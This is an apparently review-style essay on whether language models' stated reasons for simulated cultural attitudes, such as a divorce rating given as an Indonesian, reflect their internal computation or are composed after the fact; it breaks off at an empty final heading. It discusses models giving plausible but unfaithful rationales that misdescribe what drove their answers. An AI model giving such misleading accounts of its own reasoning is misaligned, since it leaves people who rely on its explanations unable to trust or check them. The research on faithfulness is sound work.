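# Whether language models' stated reasons reflect their internal representations or are made up after the fact

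## What a stated reason is and what would make it faithful

Large language models are programs that continue text. Most will state an opinion on a moral or political question and give reasons for it when asked. Social scientists also use them as stand-ins for survey respondents, telling the model whose opinion to give. Researchers disagree about how much a model's stated reasons reveal about how it reached its answer.

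Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer as a resident of Indonesia and asks how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model writes 4. Asked why, it writes that marriage is a sacred bond, that divorce brings shame on two families, and that it can still be right when a husband is violent. The 4 is a simulated attitude, the stance a model states when asked to answer as a described person or group. "Resident of Indonesia" is the cultural frame, the part of the prompt that names the country or culture. The explanation is a rationale, or stated reason, which is text that gives a model's reasons for an answer. This rationale is plausible for a respondent, but a reader cannot tell from it whether family shame influenced the 4.

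### How the answer and the reason get written

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) explains, it conditions each token on the prompt and its own output so far. It therefore matters whether the answer or the reason comes first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives a formula for each order. In these formulas, x is the prompt, y is the answer, z is the rationale, and p(y | x) is the probability of each possible answer given the prompt.

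- Answer first: the model draws y from p(y | x), then z from p(z | x, y).
- Reason first: the model draws z from p(z | x), then y from p(y | x, z).

In a rationale-first answer, the model writes its reason before the number, so it computes the number from text that already mentions sacred bonds and shame, and that text can affect the number. A chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, can affect the answer in the same way. In an affordable-housing experiment, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for a rationale first changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices.

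A rationale that follows the answer is called post-hoc, whether or not it is true. It cannot have caused the 4, because the model had already written the 4. But asking for a rationale in the same prompt as the question can affect the answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared models' risky choices with and without a request to explain them. Asking for one sentence moved most models closer to the choices of a textbook rational agent, while asking for a full mathematical explanation often left them less rational than the one-sentence request did. Many current models also write a chain of thought before showing any answer. A rationale given after the answer is still post-hoc, but it may summarise that earlier text.

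A post-hoc rationale can draw on the visible text and on the model's earlier internal computation. Given the text "Indonesia", "divorce" and "4", a model can write whatever usually justifies such a rating. The model also computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each of its layers, the successive stages of its processing. *Curved Inference* (2025) describes how hidden states stay fixed once computed, and how the model reuses stored values derived from them as it continues writing. Some of the computation behind the 4 therefore remains available when the model starts writing its reasons.

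That store can hold conclusions as well as raw input. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) examined prompts containing a field whose value settles a decision. While still reading, the models worked out the answer and stored it at later punctuation marks and line breaks. The decision then relied on those stored answers, and the field's own stored values contributed less than 1% to it. Models therefore have a record of their conclusions in tasks like these, but this doesn't show that they use it when explaining themselves. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes an explanation as another output computed from a context that includes the original answer, not a trace of internal activity. How much access models have to their own processing remains in dispute.

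### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

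This distinction means that human raters cannot score faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if raters understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the highlighted punctuation would warn them off bad answers, but every highlight would misdescribe what the model relied on.

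If a panel of Indonesians found the reasons for the 4 convincing, that would be evidence that the reasons are plausible, and perhaps of what the model has learned about Indonesia, but not of what produced the number. Comparing the reasons with one human explanation is a crude test even of plausibility because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes, people give different and equally valid reasons for the same judgement on subjective questions.

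An explanation can become more plausible to people while becoming less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. This is a kind of counterfactual edit, a change to a feature of the input to test whether the answer changes. Larger models more often produced edits that changed their decisions. A prompt that guided the models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to what people would point to, but less faithful.

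Jacovi and Goldberg add that nobody should expect perfect faithfulness. A short explanation of a large computation leaves things out, so the two will always diverge on some input. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input. For example, a three-sentence explanation about divorce might describe a model's answers for Indonesia quite well but its answers for Sweden badly.

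"Faithful" can also mean either that the rationale describes the causes of the answer or that the answer depends on the rationale. An answer never depends on a post-hoc rationale, but the rationale may still describe the answer's causes accurately. When the rationale comes first, the answer may depend on it even if it leaves out the main cause. For example, suppose an earlier survey item about religion acted as a cue (an added hint or biasing feature that can move the answer) and pushed the model towards low ratings, but the written reasons never mention it. Those reasons may still have helped to produce the 4. Tests of the two properties can therefore disagree. Sun trained models to score better on one measure of faithfulness at a time and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to other measures.

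### The same problem in people

Psychologists studied this problem in people long before language models existed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs chosen to influence their answers to later questions. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to prompt "Tide" when they were asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They gave reasons such as that their mother used Tide or that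 they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked for their reasons, they may not consult any memory of the process that led to their response, and may instead judge which causes would plausibly produce it. Their most telling evidence is a study in which 152 students read an extract from a John Updike novel, with certain passages removed for some of them. The passages made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact. Most students who had read the passages said they increased the impact, and students who had not read them predicted nearly the same effect, so the reports were no more accurate than the predictions.

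This matters for models because a stated reason can be accurate even if the model has no access to the process that produced its answer. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's reports are sometimes correct, but attributed the correct ones to common-sense theories that happened to be true. A model could likewise give family shame as its reason because its training text often links shame with divorce. If shame did lower the rating, that reason would be accurate, but the model would have produced it using only information available to an outside observer.

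The 1977 studies had weaknesses, several of which the researchers conceded. Some people may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more to their choice. And a difference between groups cannot show which individual was mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided the last problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) immediately, and no more than 26% when the researchers counted every form of detection.

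In most cases, then, people explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which choices were real found these explanations as emotional, detailed and certain as those for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had. A few cited features of the face they had picked, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, so their reports still reflected something of the real choice. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method, which it calls choice blindness, as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, and researchers have since adapted it to language models.

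It is uncertain how far the analogy with people holds. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, suggests that models may produce something structurally similar to human confabulation. When a model chose changes to speed up computer code, 72% of its changes helped, but measurements supported only 41% of its explanations. This shows that a model can make good choices without explaining them well. But the explanations were about how the code would behave, so the results leave open whether a model's account of its own answer is faithful.

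### Three hypotheses about the 4

Under the reporting hypothesis, the considerations in the rationale affected the rating, and the model writes them down because some of the same internal information shapes both the rating and the rationale. Adding to the prompt that both families welcome the divorce should then raise the rating, while changing something the rationale leaves out should have little effect. The rationale should also improve simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's answers. For example, someone who has read the rationale about shame should predict the model's rating of cohabitation better than someone who has seen only the rating of 4.

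The construction hypothesis holds that the model has no settled rating, or only a weak leaning, until it writes its rationale, and that the writing determines the rating. Ratings written after a rationale should then differ from ratings written without one. If a researcher rewrites the rationale partway through so that it focuses on personal freedom, the rating should rise. The hypothesis can apply only when the reasons come before the answer.

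If the justification hypothesis is right, something other than the stated reasons produces the number, and the model composes reasons to fit it. If we change the 4 in the transcript to an 8 and ask why, the model should defend the 8 just as fluently. It should also leave out any cue that moved the rating, unless the cue would sound like a good reason. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar rival hypothesis, in which a predictor is followed by a narrator. The paper is about whether models can explain human decisions, but the comparison it suggests also applies here. We can give a second model only the frame, the question and the 4. If its reasons are as good as the first model's, the quality of those reasons is no evidence that the first model is reporting how it reached the 4.

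None of these predictions is decisive alone. The rating would also rise when the families approve if the model's stated reason were only a correct guess based on common sense. Ratings can also vary from run to run, and even with punctuation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues stress, so the result of a single edited prompt is very weak evidence.

The hypotheses can also all be true of the same reply. The frame may make the model likely to give a low rating before it writes anything. A sentence about religion, written before the number, may lower the rating further. The remark about violent husbands might be there only because answers of this kind usually include such a remark. It therefore makes more sense to judge each consideration in a rationale separately than to judge the rationale as a whole.

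### Looking inside the model

Hidden states can provide evidence that the text cannot. The information they carry is called an internal representation, and researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. For example, researchers could collect the hidden states from thousands of prompts just before the model writes its rating, then train a probe to tell low ratings from high ones. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes predicted whether a model's answer would be correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

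To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change or block part of its internal activity and see whether the output changes. *Latent Introspection* (2026) added a vector representing a concept to a model's middle layers while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The visible text was already fixed and the vector was gone, so the model could detect the injection only from stored states. The same logic applies to an opinion on divorce, though its causes are very different from a planted concept. If weakening the representation of family shame raised the rating and also removed shame from the rationale, that would be evidence that the rationale reports what the model used. If only the rationale changed, the rating must have come from elsewhere.

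### What "underlying" means for a role

The view underlying a simulated attitude could mean whatever drove this role-played answer of 4 on divorce, such as the model's representations of Indonesia and of how survey respondents talk. It could also mean what the model represents about divorce outside the role. Without a cultural frame, the same model might answer 9.

A rationale that begins "I was raised to see marriage as sacred" is literally false, since the model had no upbringing. It can still be faithful about the role-played answer if the model gave a lower number because of the sanctity of marriage in Indonesia. It would not explain the 9. The gap between 4 and 9 doesn't show that the reasons for the 4 are made up, because the researcher asked for someone else's opinion. There is also no special reason to treat the 9 as the model's real view, since developers train chat models to answer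 in a kind of role, that of an assistant.

The two can also mix. If the model's permissive leaning outside the role turned what would have been a 3 into a 4, a complete account of the 4 would have to mention that leaning, and a rationale written in character is unlikely to. Wang asks researchers to say in advance what an explanation is supposed to be right about. That advice is much needed here because the reasons that actual Indonesians have are a third candidate, and a rationale could be faithful to the model's computation but wrong about those reasons.

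## The reasons models give when asked to answer within a culture

The most direct way to study a model's stated reasons is to collect and read many of them, since a single rationale, such as one about divorce in Indonesia, reveals little. Sorting a few thousand by the values they mention can show whether the reasons change with the country or language of the prompt, and whether they resemble the reasons people give.

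### Collecting and coding the reasons

A study of this kind has five steps.

1. Set the frame. The researcher names a country in the prompt ("answer as a resident of Indonesia") or writes the prompt in another language, and keeps everything else the same.
2. Ask for the stance, here a rating of divorce from 1 to 10. Because ratings vary from run to run, the researcher asks many times.
3. Ask why, either before or after the model gives the number.
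4. Code the reasons. A coder, which may be a person, a word-scoring program or a second language model, assigns each reason to a value or an ethical principle.
5. Compare the codes across frames, and with the reasons that people from the country give.

For the divorce example, the coder might use moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A reason that cites the sacred bond would count as sanctity, and one that cites the violent husband would count as care. Two careful coders might disagree about shame on two families, which could count as loyalty to relatives or as respect for the authority of elders.

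Suppose that sanctity then turns up in 70 of 100 Indonesian rationales and in 5 of 100 Swedish ones. The researcher can conclude that the country in the prompt changes what the model writes about, but not that sanctity lowered the rating. The model could have produced a low rating for some other reason and then written whatever usually justifies a low rating in Indonesia, and the counts would be the same.

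In the first step, researchers can write a prompt in Indonesian without asking the model to answer as an Indonesian. A difference between languages is then evidence about simulated attitudes only if the language itself works as an implicit cultural frame. The order of questions in the third step also matters, because asking for reasons first can change the answer.

### One set of dilemmas in six languages

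Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure in *One Model, Many Morals*, varying the prompt language. They gave 13 openly available models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In each language, they told the model to reason step by step and judge whether an action was permissible. The prompts assigned no persona.

The judgements differed a good deal between languages. For one set of dilemmas, the researchers compared the models' choices with the majority choices of people who had answered in each of the six languages. The models' weighted F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translated English opinions cannot explain this gap, because each language had its own human answers.

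For the reasons, Farid and colleagues concentrated on the model with the best average score, Qwen-3.5-27B, and coded its explanations in three ways.

- Values: they split each explanation into sentences and scored the words in each sentence with a dictionary that links words to the five moral foundations. They translated the dictionary from English for the other languages.
- Reasoning phases: they had GPT-4.1 read small batches of explanations and describe the stages it found, which gave a list of 15, such as identifying the problem or analysing who is affected. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, then marked which phases each explanation contained.
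- Ethical frameworks: the same Llama model scored each explanation on ten traditions, including utilitarianism (judging an act by its consequences) and deontology (judging it by duties and rules).

Value-laden words appeared throughout the explanations, but their frequency depended on the language. They stayed frequent in English and Chinese and were consistently rarer in Hindi, where the explanations were also shorter. In Arabic, Spanish and especially Russian, they became rarer towards the end. The phases of the explanations varied less, and in every language the model mostly identified the problem and applied an ethical framework to it.

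Utilitarianism had the largest share of the framework scores in five of the six languages, between 38% and 56%. In Hindi, deontology had the largest share, at 38%. Divine command theory, which holds that an act is right because God commands it, never rose above 3%, even in Arabic.

To check the Llama coder, an expert independently coded 40 explanations, 20 in English and 20 in Hindi. Agreement on the phases was respectable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 in English and 0.68 in Hindi, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For the framework scores, the average error was 0.07 in English but 0.14 in Hindi, so the coding was less accurate in the one language that broke the pattern. Nobody checked the other four languages against a human coder. I trust the broad finding of convergence more than the Hindi exception, though even the convergence might partly reflect a coder that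 recognises consequence-based arguments most easily.

The judgements differed although the reasons were similar, which is weak evidence against the construction hypothesis that the written reasons determine the answer. If they did, reasons this similar should lead to similar judgements more often. The evidence is weak partly because the categories of reasons are broad, so two explanations can both weigh consequences and still disagree about which consequence is worse. The judgements also came from 13 models, while the coded reasons came from one.

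Farid and colleagues also looked for predictors of the judgements that do not depend on the explanations. Across 264,897 decisions on translated dilemmas, words about care in the dilemma made a verdict of "permissible" more likely in four languages. Words about loyalty made it much more likely in Hindi and less likely in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. On the dilemmas with native human answers, the researchers checked whether the values of the people who had judged each dilemma predicted the models' choices. No value did so reliably in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. A duty-based explanation in Hindi is therefore poor evidence that the model's Hindi judgements follow the values of Hindi speakers.

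The reasons also don't seem to be copied from training data. For OLMo-2-32B, a model with searchable training data, only about 3% of the text in its English responses matched the retrieved training passages word for word. These matches were mostly in the middle of the reasoning rather than in the final decision. This rules out large-scale word-for-word copying, but a model can repeat a familiar argument in new words, and a matching passage does not show what caused a judgement.

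In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) put moral and cultural questions in English, Chinese and Hindi to DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a long visible chain of thought before it answers. The model reasoned for significantly longer in English than in Chinese, and its responses displayed different cultural values in each language. The researchers call this initial evidence. The results differ somewhat from the convergence in Qwen's explanations but need not conflict with it, since two explanations can share an ethical framework and favour different cultural values.

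R1 gives its reasons before its answer, so they could help produce it, but their length doesn't show whether they do. According to Marjanović and colleagues, R1's training included rewards for correct answers, format, consistent language, and helpful and harmless responses. None of these directly rewarded a chain of thought for describing the computation behind an answer.

### What people say about their own choices

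The last step of the procedure requires reasons from people. For *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) collected these in the same six languages. Their dataset, UniMoral, supplied the native human answers in the language comparison above. It combines dilemmas modelled on established psychological tests with dilemmas from Reddit, each with two possible actions.

In the detailed version of the study, participants chose an action and explained the choice and its consequences. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well the action fitted four principles: following rules, doing good for the majority, respecting rights and showing good character. They used a similar scale to rate eight possible influences, including emotions, relationships, laws and sacred values. Participants also completed questionnaires about their moral and cultural values.

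All six language groups rated good character highly. Arabic and Hindi speakers also emphasized rights, Spanish speakers the good of the majority, and Russian speakers duty. Arabic and Hindi speakers reported being influenced more by sacred values than other groups did, and Chinese speakers reported being influenced more by politeness. Qwen's explanations look more uniform. For example, its explanations in Russian were mainly utilitarian, while Russian speakers leaned towards duty. The comparison is rough because people rated their own reasons on four principles, while a model scored Qwen's on ten, and Qwen's explanations also covered other dilemmas.

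Kumar and Jurgens also tested whether three small models could predict a person's choice and reasons from that person's moral values, cultural values, self-description or earlier decisions. The models did not predict the chosen action significantly better than chance. They beat chance at naming the most important influence on a choice once they had seen it. Kumar and Jurgens suspect that this second task depends more on surface patterns in language than on moral reasoning. Newer models may do better on both tasks, but the result shows that a model can be better at attaching a reason to a known choice than at predicting the choice.

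Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, asked for people's values in a more structured way. They recruited more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for their Re³Culture dataset. Each participant picked a realistic question, ranked the values that mattered for it, and wrote a response guided by the ranking. A language model judged 95.3% of the responses consistent with the ranked values.

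The researchers then swapped the top two values and left the response unchanged. Consistency fell to 84.5%, which shows that the order carries some information. But the test is lenient, since the judge still accepted most of the false rankings. This is probably because few responses make the order of the underlying values clear. Even with the true ranking, the judge found that the response clearly reflected the order in only 34.9% of cases, compared with 12.5% for the false ranking.

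People can write answers that fit the values they say they hold, at least when they rank those values before answering and have instructions to follow them. This doesn't show that the values produced their judgements. Someone who already disapproved of divorce could rank family duty highest because it suits that view, then write a response to match. Nisbett and Wilson's participants also gave sensible reasons that had little to do with what had influenced their judgements.

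The result is even less conclusive for models, because the test examined responses people wrote. A model could score just as well under any of the three hypotheses about the 4, since all of them predict reasons that fit the rating.

Re³Culture also found that the same answer can rest on different reasons, which limits what anyone can infer from an answer alone. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean stressed accurate and verifiable information, while the Chinese participant stressed social harm and public order. Similarly, a rating of 4 on divorce could rest on religion, concern for children or fear of gossip.

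General value profiles don't answer the question either. Yao and colleagues used each participant's answers to a standard values questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If a person's own profile predicts so little, checking a rationale against a national profile of Indonesia is a very weak test.

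### Made-up reasons that improve predictions

A rationale can be useful even when nobody knows whether it is true. Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, using real answers from American opinion surveys. They gave a model a person's demographic details and eight of that person's earlier answers. A model wrote a reason that the person might plausibly give for each earlier answer. They then added these reasons to the description and asked the model to predict the person's answers to new questions.

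With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 49.6% to as much as 54.4%. The best version asked for reasons that drew on beliefs about the world, such as whether it is safe or dull. Reasons without that guidance did nearly as well, at 53.7%. In a smaller test, 100 people wrote reasons for their own answers. Accuracy was 48.5% with their reasons, 46.7% with the best generated reasons, and 39.4% with no reasons. The difference between the human and generated reasons was not statistically significant.

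The researchers don't claim that the model had worked out why people hold their opinions, and they say that a generated reason may not be the person's actual one. For example, GPT-4 wrote several explanations of why one older man was somewhat dissatisfied with his job, including growing paperwork, a lack of social contact, and a desire for novelty. Across the survey test, the different kinds of rationale raised accuracy by similar amounts, from 53.5% to 54.4%. Reasons with quite different content can evidently help about equally, so their usefulness is weak evidence of which one is right.

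It is less clear how the reasons help. They may spell out what else tends to go with an opinion. For instance, a sentence about valuing stability links a complaint about work to views on savings or crime. Length doesn't explain the benefit, since Joshi and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the reasons and accuracy. The benefit also depends on the task. When the researchers predicted film ratings with GPT-4, unguided reasons lowered accuracy from 34.8% to 24.8%, but three of the four kinds of guided reason raised it, the best to 39.9%.

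None of this shows how the model reached its predictions. The generated reasons are about the person's earlier answers, and the model receives them as input before the new question. They may well influence the prediction, but they don't explain it. The closest the study came to such an explanation was a version in which GPT-4 reasoned step by step about the new question before answering. That version scored 49.2%, slightly below the version with no reasoning.

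If the method were applied to Indonesia, a model would explain why a particular woman said religion is very important to her, then predict how she rated divorce. The explanation might improve the prediction because it is true of her, or because the model associates religion, family and divorce in ways that are often right. Joshi and colleagues tested the method only on people in the United States, so it is unknown whether the gain would carry over to Indonesia.

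### When the country explains too much

Associations of that kind are often far too strong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how much a demographic fact reveals about a person's opinions, first among real survey respondents and then among simulated ones. Their measure, eta-squared (η²), is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

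A value of 0 means that knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, and 1 means that the group determines the answer. The researchers subtract the human value from the model's value to get what they call a stereotyping index. A positive index means that group identity predicts the model's answers better than it predicts people's answers.

Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60% to 69% in the models. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% among people and up to about 67% in the models. Unlike real conservatives, simulated ones hardly disagree with one another about women and work.

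Some of this exaggeration may come from the set-up. The model in the American test received only seven facts, whereas a real person's answer depends on their whole life. If the model gives the most likely answer for each combination of facts, those facts will account for nearly all the variation in its answers. But the effect persisted when the researchers asked for a probability for every option instead of a single answer. On questions from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median index of about 0.10 with either format. Among the four models that Chen and colleagues tested, the more capable ones stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest, and often more.

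Country labels can have the same effect. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the differences between simulated countries with the differences between real ones. When the prompt said only that the respondent had been born in a country and lived there, the divergence between simulated countries was 184% to 501% of the human level, depending on the model and the survey. The prompt "Answer as a resident of Indonesia" likewise gives the model only a country label.

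More detail in the prompt did not by itself fix the problem. One method gave each simulated person a long list of demographic facts, personality traits, beliefs and habits, and it shrank the differences between countries to 14–59% of the human level. Chae and colleagues note that this method drew the attributes without regard to country, which may have caused part of the flattening. Their measure captures only the size of the differences, so swapping two countries would not change the score.

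Neither study collected rationales, so applying their findings to stated reasons is an inference. Suppose the word "Indonesia" pulls the divorce rating too low because the model links the country too strongly with religion and family honour. The same link would lead the model to cite religion and family honour when asked for its reasons. The rating and the reasons would agree and sound Indonesian, but both would overstate how much Indonesians have in common.

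A rationale like this might be faithful if the stereotype did lower the rating, though it would still misrepresent Indonesians. But the model might instead have used the stereotype only when writing the explanation, and the text would read the same.

People from the country may not spot the stereotype when they check a model's reasons. In Re³Culture, participants gave both their own values and the values they thought their community expected. The models' simulated answers were nearly always closer to the expected values. Models seem to pick up the publicly visible version of a culture, which its members recognise even when they don't share it. For example, an Indonesian reader might well agree that people say divorce shames both families, even if that concern doesn't affect their own view of divorce.

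### How much credit a good reason deserves

Wang's position paper offers a way to sort these results by separating three achievements: predicting a decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A model gets credit for prediction if it matches choices it has not seen, for a rationale if readers find it coherent and informed, and for explanation only if there is evidence that its account tracks whatever shaped the decision. Wang argues that current models have earned credit for the first two but not yet for the third.

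The argument is that a system could get the same results by simpler means than explaining its decision. It could see the decision and then write a reason for it, which is how Joshi and colleagues generated their rationales. It could also repeat familiar psychological vocabulary or produce text that judges happen to like. If such a system would pass a test, passing it is not evidence that a model is explaining its decision. By that standard, counts of utilitarian or sanctity-based reasons support only a claim about what models write.

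Some researchers reasonably object that explanation is a practical matter of helping someone understand or challenge a decision, and a plausible rationale may do that. Others point out that people's accounts of themselves are unreliable too, so it seems unfair to hold models to a higher standard. Wang replies that psychologists also treat people's accounts as data that need checking. That seems right for research. A plausible reason may be enough for a company testing an advertisement, but not for a researcher who claims to know why Indonesians disapprove of divorce.

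Wang does treat rationales as a useful source of hypotheses, and their origin matters much less for that purpose. If family shame keeps appearing in a model's rationales, a researcher can write two versions of a story about a divorce, one in which both families approve and one in which they object, and ask Indonesians to rate each. A difference in the ratings would support the hypothesis that family disapproval matters, even if the model wrote about shame only because such answers usually mention it. Having the model rate the same two stories would test a separate claim, that disapproval affects the model's own rating.

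The hypotheses will probably favour reasons that people often write down. If simulated answers follow the visible version of a culture, as they did in Re³Culture, honour and religion may come up many times before the cost of going to court or the fear of losing the children. To find reasons like the last two, a researcher may still have to start by asking Indonesians.

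## Experiments that reorder reason and answer or replace the answer

Counting the values in a model's rationales doesn't show whether the rationales affect its answers. To test that, researchers change the reason or the answer and see how this affects the other. They can ask for the reason before the answer, corrupt the reasoning partway through, or tell the model it gave an answer it never gave and ask why.

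### The same housing questions in three formats

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* has the most detailed test of how the order of reason and answer affects simulated attitudes. The models answered as Americans with a given party (Democrat, Republican or Independent) and housing situation (renting, paying a mortgage or owning outright). They answered how much they supported an affordable-housing project and how they would vote on it, once for a project an eighth of a mile from home and once for a project two miles away. All four answers used a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers meant more support.

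The researchers prepared 90 prompt sets, five for each combination of party, housing situation and question order. Three openly available models, Qwen 2.5 14B, Phi-4 14B and Gemma 3 12B, went through every set in three formats:

- Direct: the model gives only its choice.
- Choice-first: the model gives its choice, then a brief explanation.
- Rationale-first: the model gives a brief explanation, then its choice.

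With four questions in each set, this produced 360 comparisons per model between the direct answers and those in each of the other formats.

| | Qwen | Phi | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-first answers that matched the direct answer | 96.4% | 79.4% | 98.6% |
| Rationale-first answers that matched the direct answer | 79.4% | 70.3% | 64.7% |
| Further fall in agreement, in percentage points | 17.0 | 9.1 | 33.9 |
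| Rationale-first answers less supportive than the direct answer | 18.3% | 15.3% | 35.3% |
| Rationale-first answers more supportive than the direct answer | 2.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

Rationale-first answers therefore differed from direct answers in 20.6% of comparisons for Qwen, 29.7% for Phi and 35.3% for Gemma. The reasons don't account for all of these differences. The models chose their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed even if the researchers had run the same format twice.

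This effect can be large. Suppose a model picks one option with probability p and another option the rest of the time. Two independent runs then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.9, they agree 82% of the time and differ 18% of the time, even though the question is the same.

The choice-first format provides a rough baseline because each explanation comes after the choice and can't affect it. Only 1.4% of Gemma's choice-first answers differed from its direct ones, so random variation can hardly explain the 35.3% that differed when the reason came first. Random variation should also push answers in both directions, but every change in Gemma's answers was towards less support. The average fell by 0.356 points, so nearly all the changes were of a single point. Qwen's changes were also mostly downward, and its baseline was 3.6%.

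Phi's results are much harder to interpret. Its choice-first answers differed from its direct answers in 20.6% of comparisons, and its rationale-first changes went up almost as often as down. Most of the 29.7% may therefore have little to do with writing the reason first. But random variation may not explain all of the 20.6%. In the study's main runs, Phi's answers to the support questions didn't vary in at least half of the combinations of party, housing situation and question. Answers that stable shouldn't often change by chance, unless the variation was concentrated in the remaining combinations.

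Something else about the choice-first format may have changed Phi's answers, such as the request for an explanation, since such requests changed answers in the tests of risky choices. Each run also covered several questions, so a rationale for an earlier question may already have been in the text when the model answered a later one. In that case, only the first answer would have had no reason before it. If the earlier reasons affected later answers, subtracting the baseline would understate how much reasons can affect answers.

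The design included only one direct run of each prompt set. A second would have measured the random variation separately. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) included a control of this kind in a study of how models change their answers to factual questions. In one condition, the researchers hid the model's earlier answer, gave it no new information and asked again. They attributed any change to random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

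### What changes when the reason comes first

Even with these uncertainties, the results for Gemma and Qwen show that asking for a reason first can change a simulated attitude. This fits part of the construction hypothesis, that writing the rationale determines the answer. But about two-thirds of Gemma's answers and four-fifths of Qwen's stayed the same, which doesn't fit the stronger claim that the models had no settled answer until they wrote a rationale.

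The reasons changed as well as the answers. The researchers used keywords to detect 11 kinds of consideration, including distance, property values, fairness and uncertainty. When the rationale came before the choice, mentions of distance rose by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. In Qwen's rationales, mentions of affordability fell by 15 points and mentions of neighbourhoods rose by 14. In Phi's, mentions of uncertainty rose by 27 points.

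A rationale written after a choice therefore differs from the one the model would have written beforehand. This may be partly because the choices changed too, since a model that has become less supportive has different choices to justify. But that doesn't explain Phi's results well, because its average support barely changed while its mentions of distance rose more than those of the other two models. Gemma's answers changed most, and its mentions of distance rose least. Three models provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest that counting mentions of a consideration is a poor way to estimate its effect.

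The format experiment does not show why writing a rationale first changed the answers. The content may have mattered, with a sentence about traffic making the model less supportive. Writing several sentences of any kind might also make a model more cautious. To separate these effects, a researcher could give the model a rationale with different content but the same length and tone, then ask for its choice. Even if the content mattered, the rationale could omit the main cause of the answer, such as the party named in the prompt.

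Individual answers can also change while average results stay the same. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three models answer 16 questions about gender, politics and religion in place of 100 real respondents to the World Values Survey. The models either answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first. GPT-4o-mini matched the real answer to 40% of the gender questions and 41% of the politics questions with either method. Across the three models, the researchers found no significant difference between the two methods in accuracy or in the diversity of the answers.

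This doesn't necessarily conflict with the housing results. Phi changed almost 30% of its answers while its average moved by only 0.011 points. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether reasoning likewise changed many of the simulated survey answers, making some right and others wrong, or changed hardly any.

Yu and colleagues also gave the model a wider range of views. For each demographic fact, such as sex or education, a model generated five claims about the survey question and summarised where they agreed and conflicted. The model then answered with these summaries in its prompt. Its answers became more varied but no more accurate overall, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the gender questions fell to 30%.

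One respondent, a man born in the 1970s with a middling education, had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model wrote that he valued education equally for both and answered "strongly disagree". When the summaries included a claim that boys benefit more, the model still disagreed and still wrote about equal access. So a consideration can appear in the text before the answer without much visible effect on it.

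### Reasoning and the values in an answer

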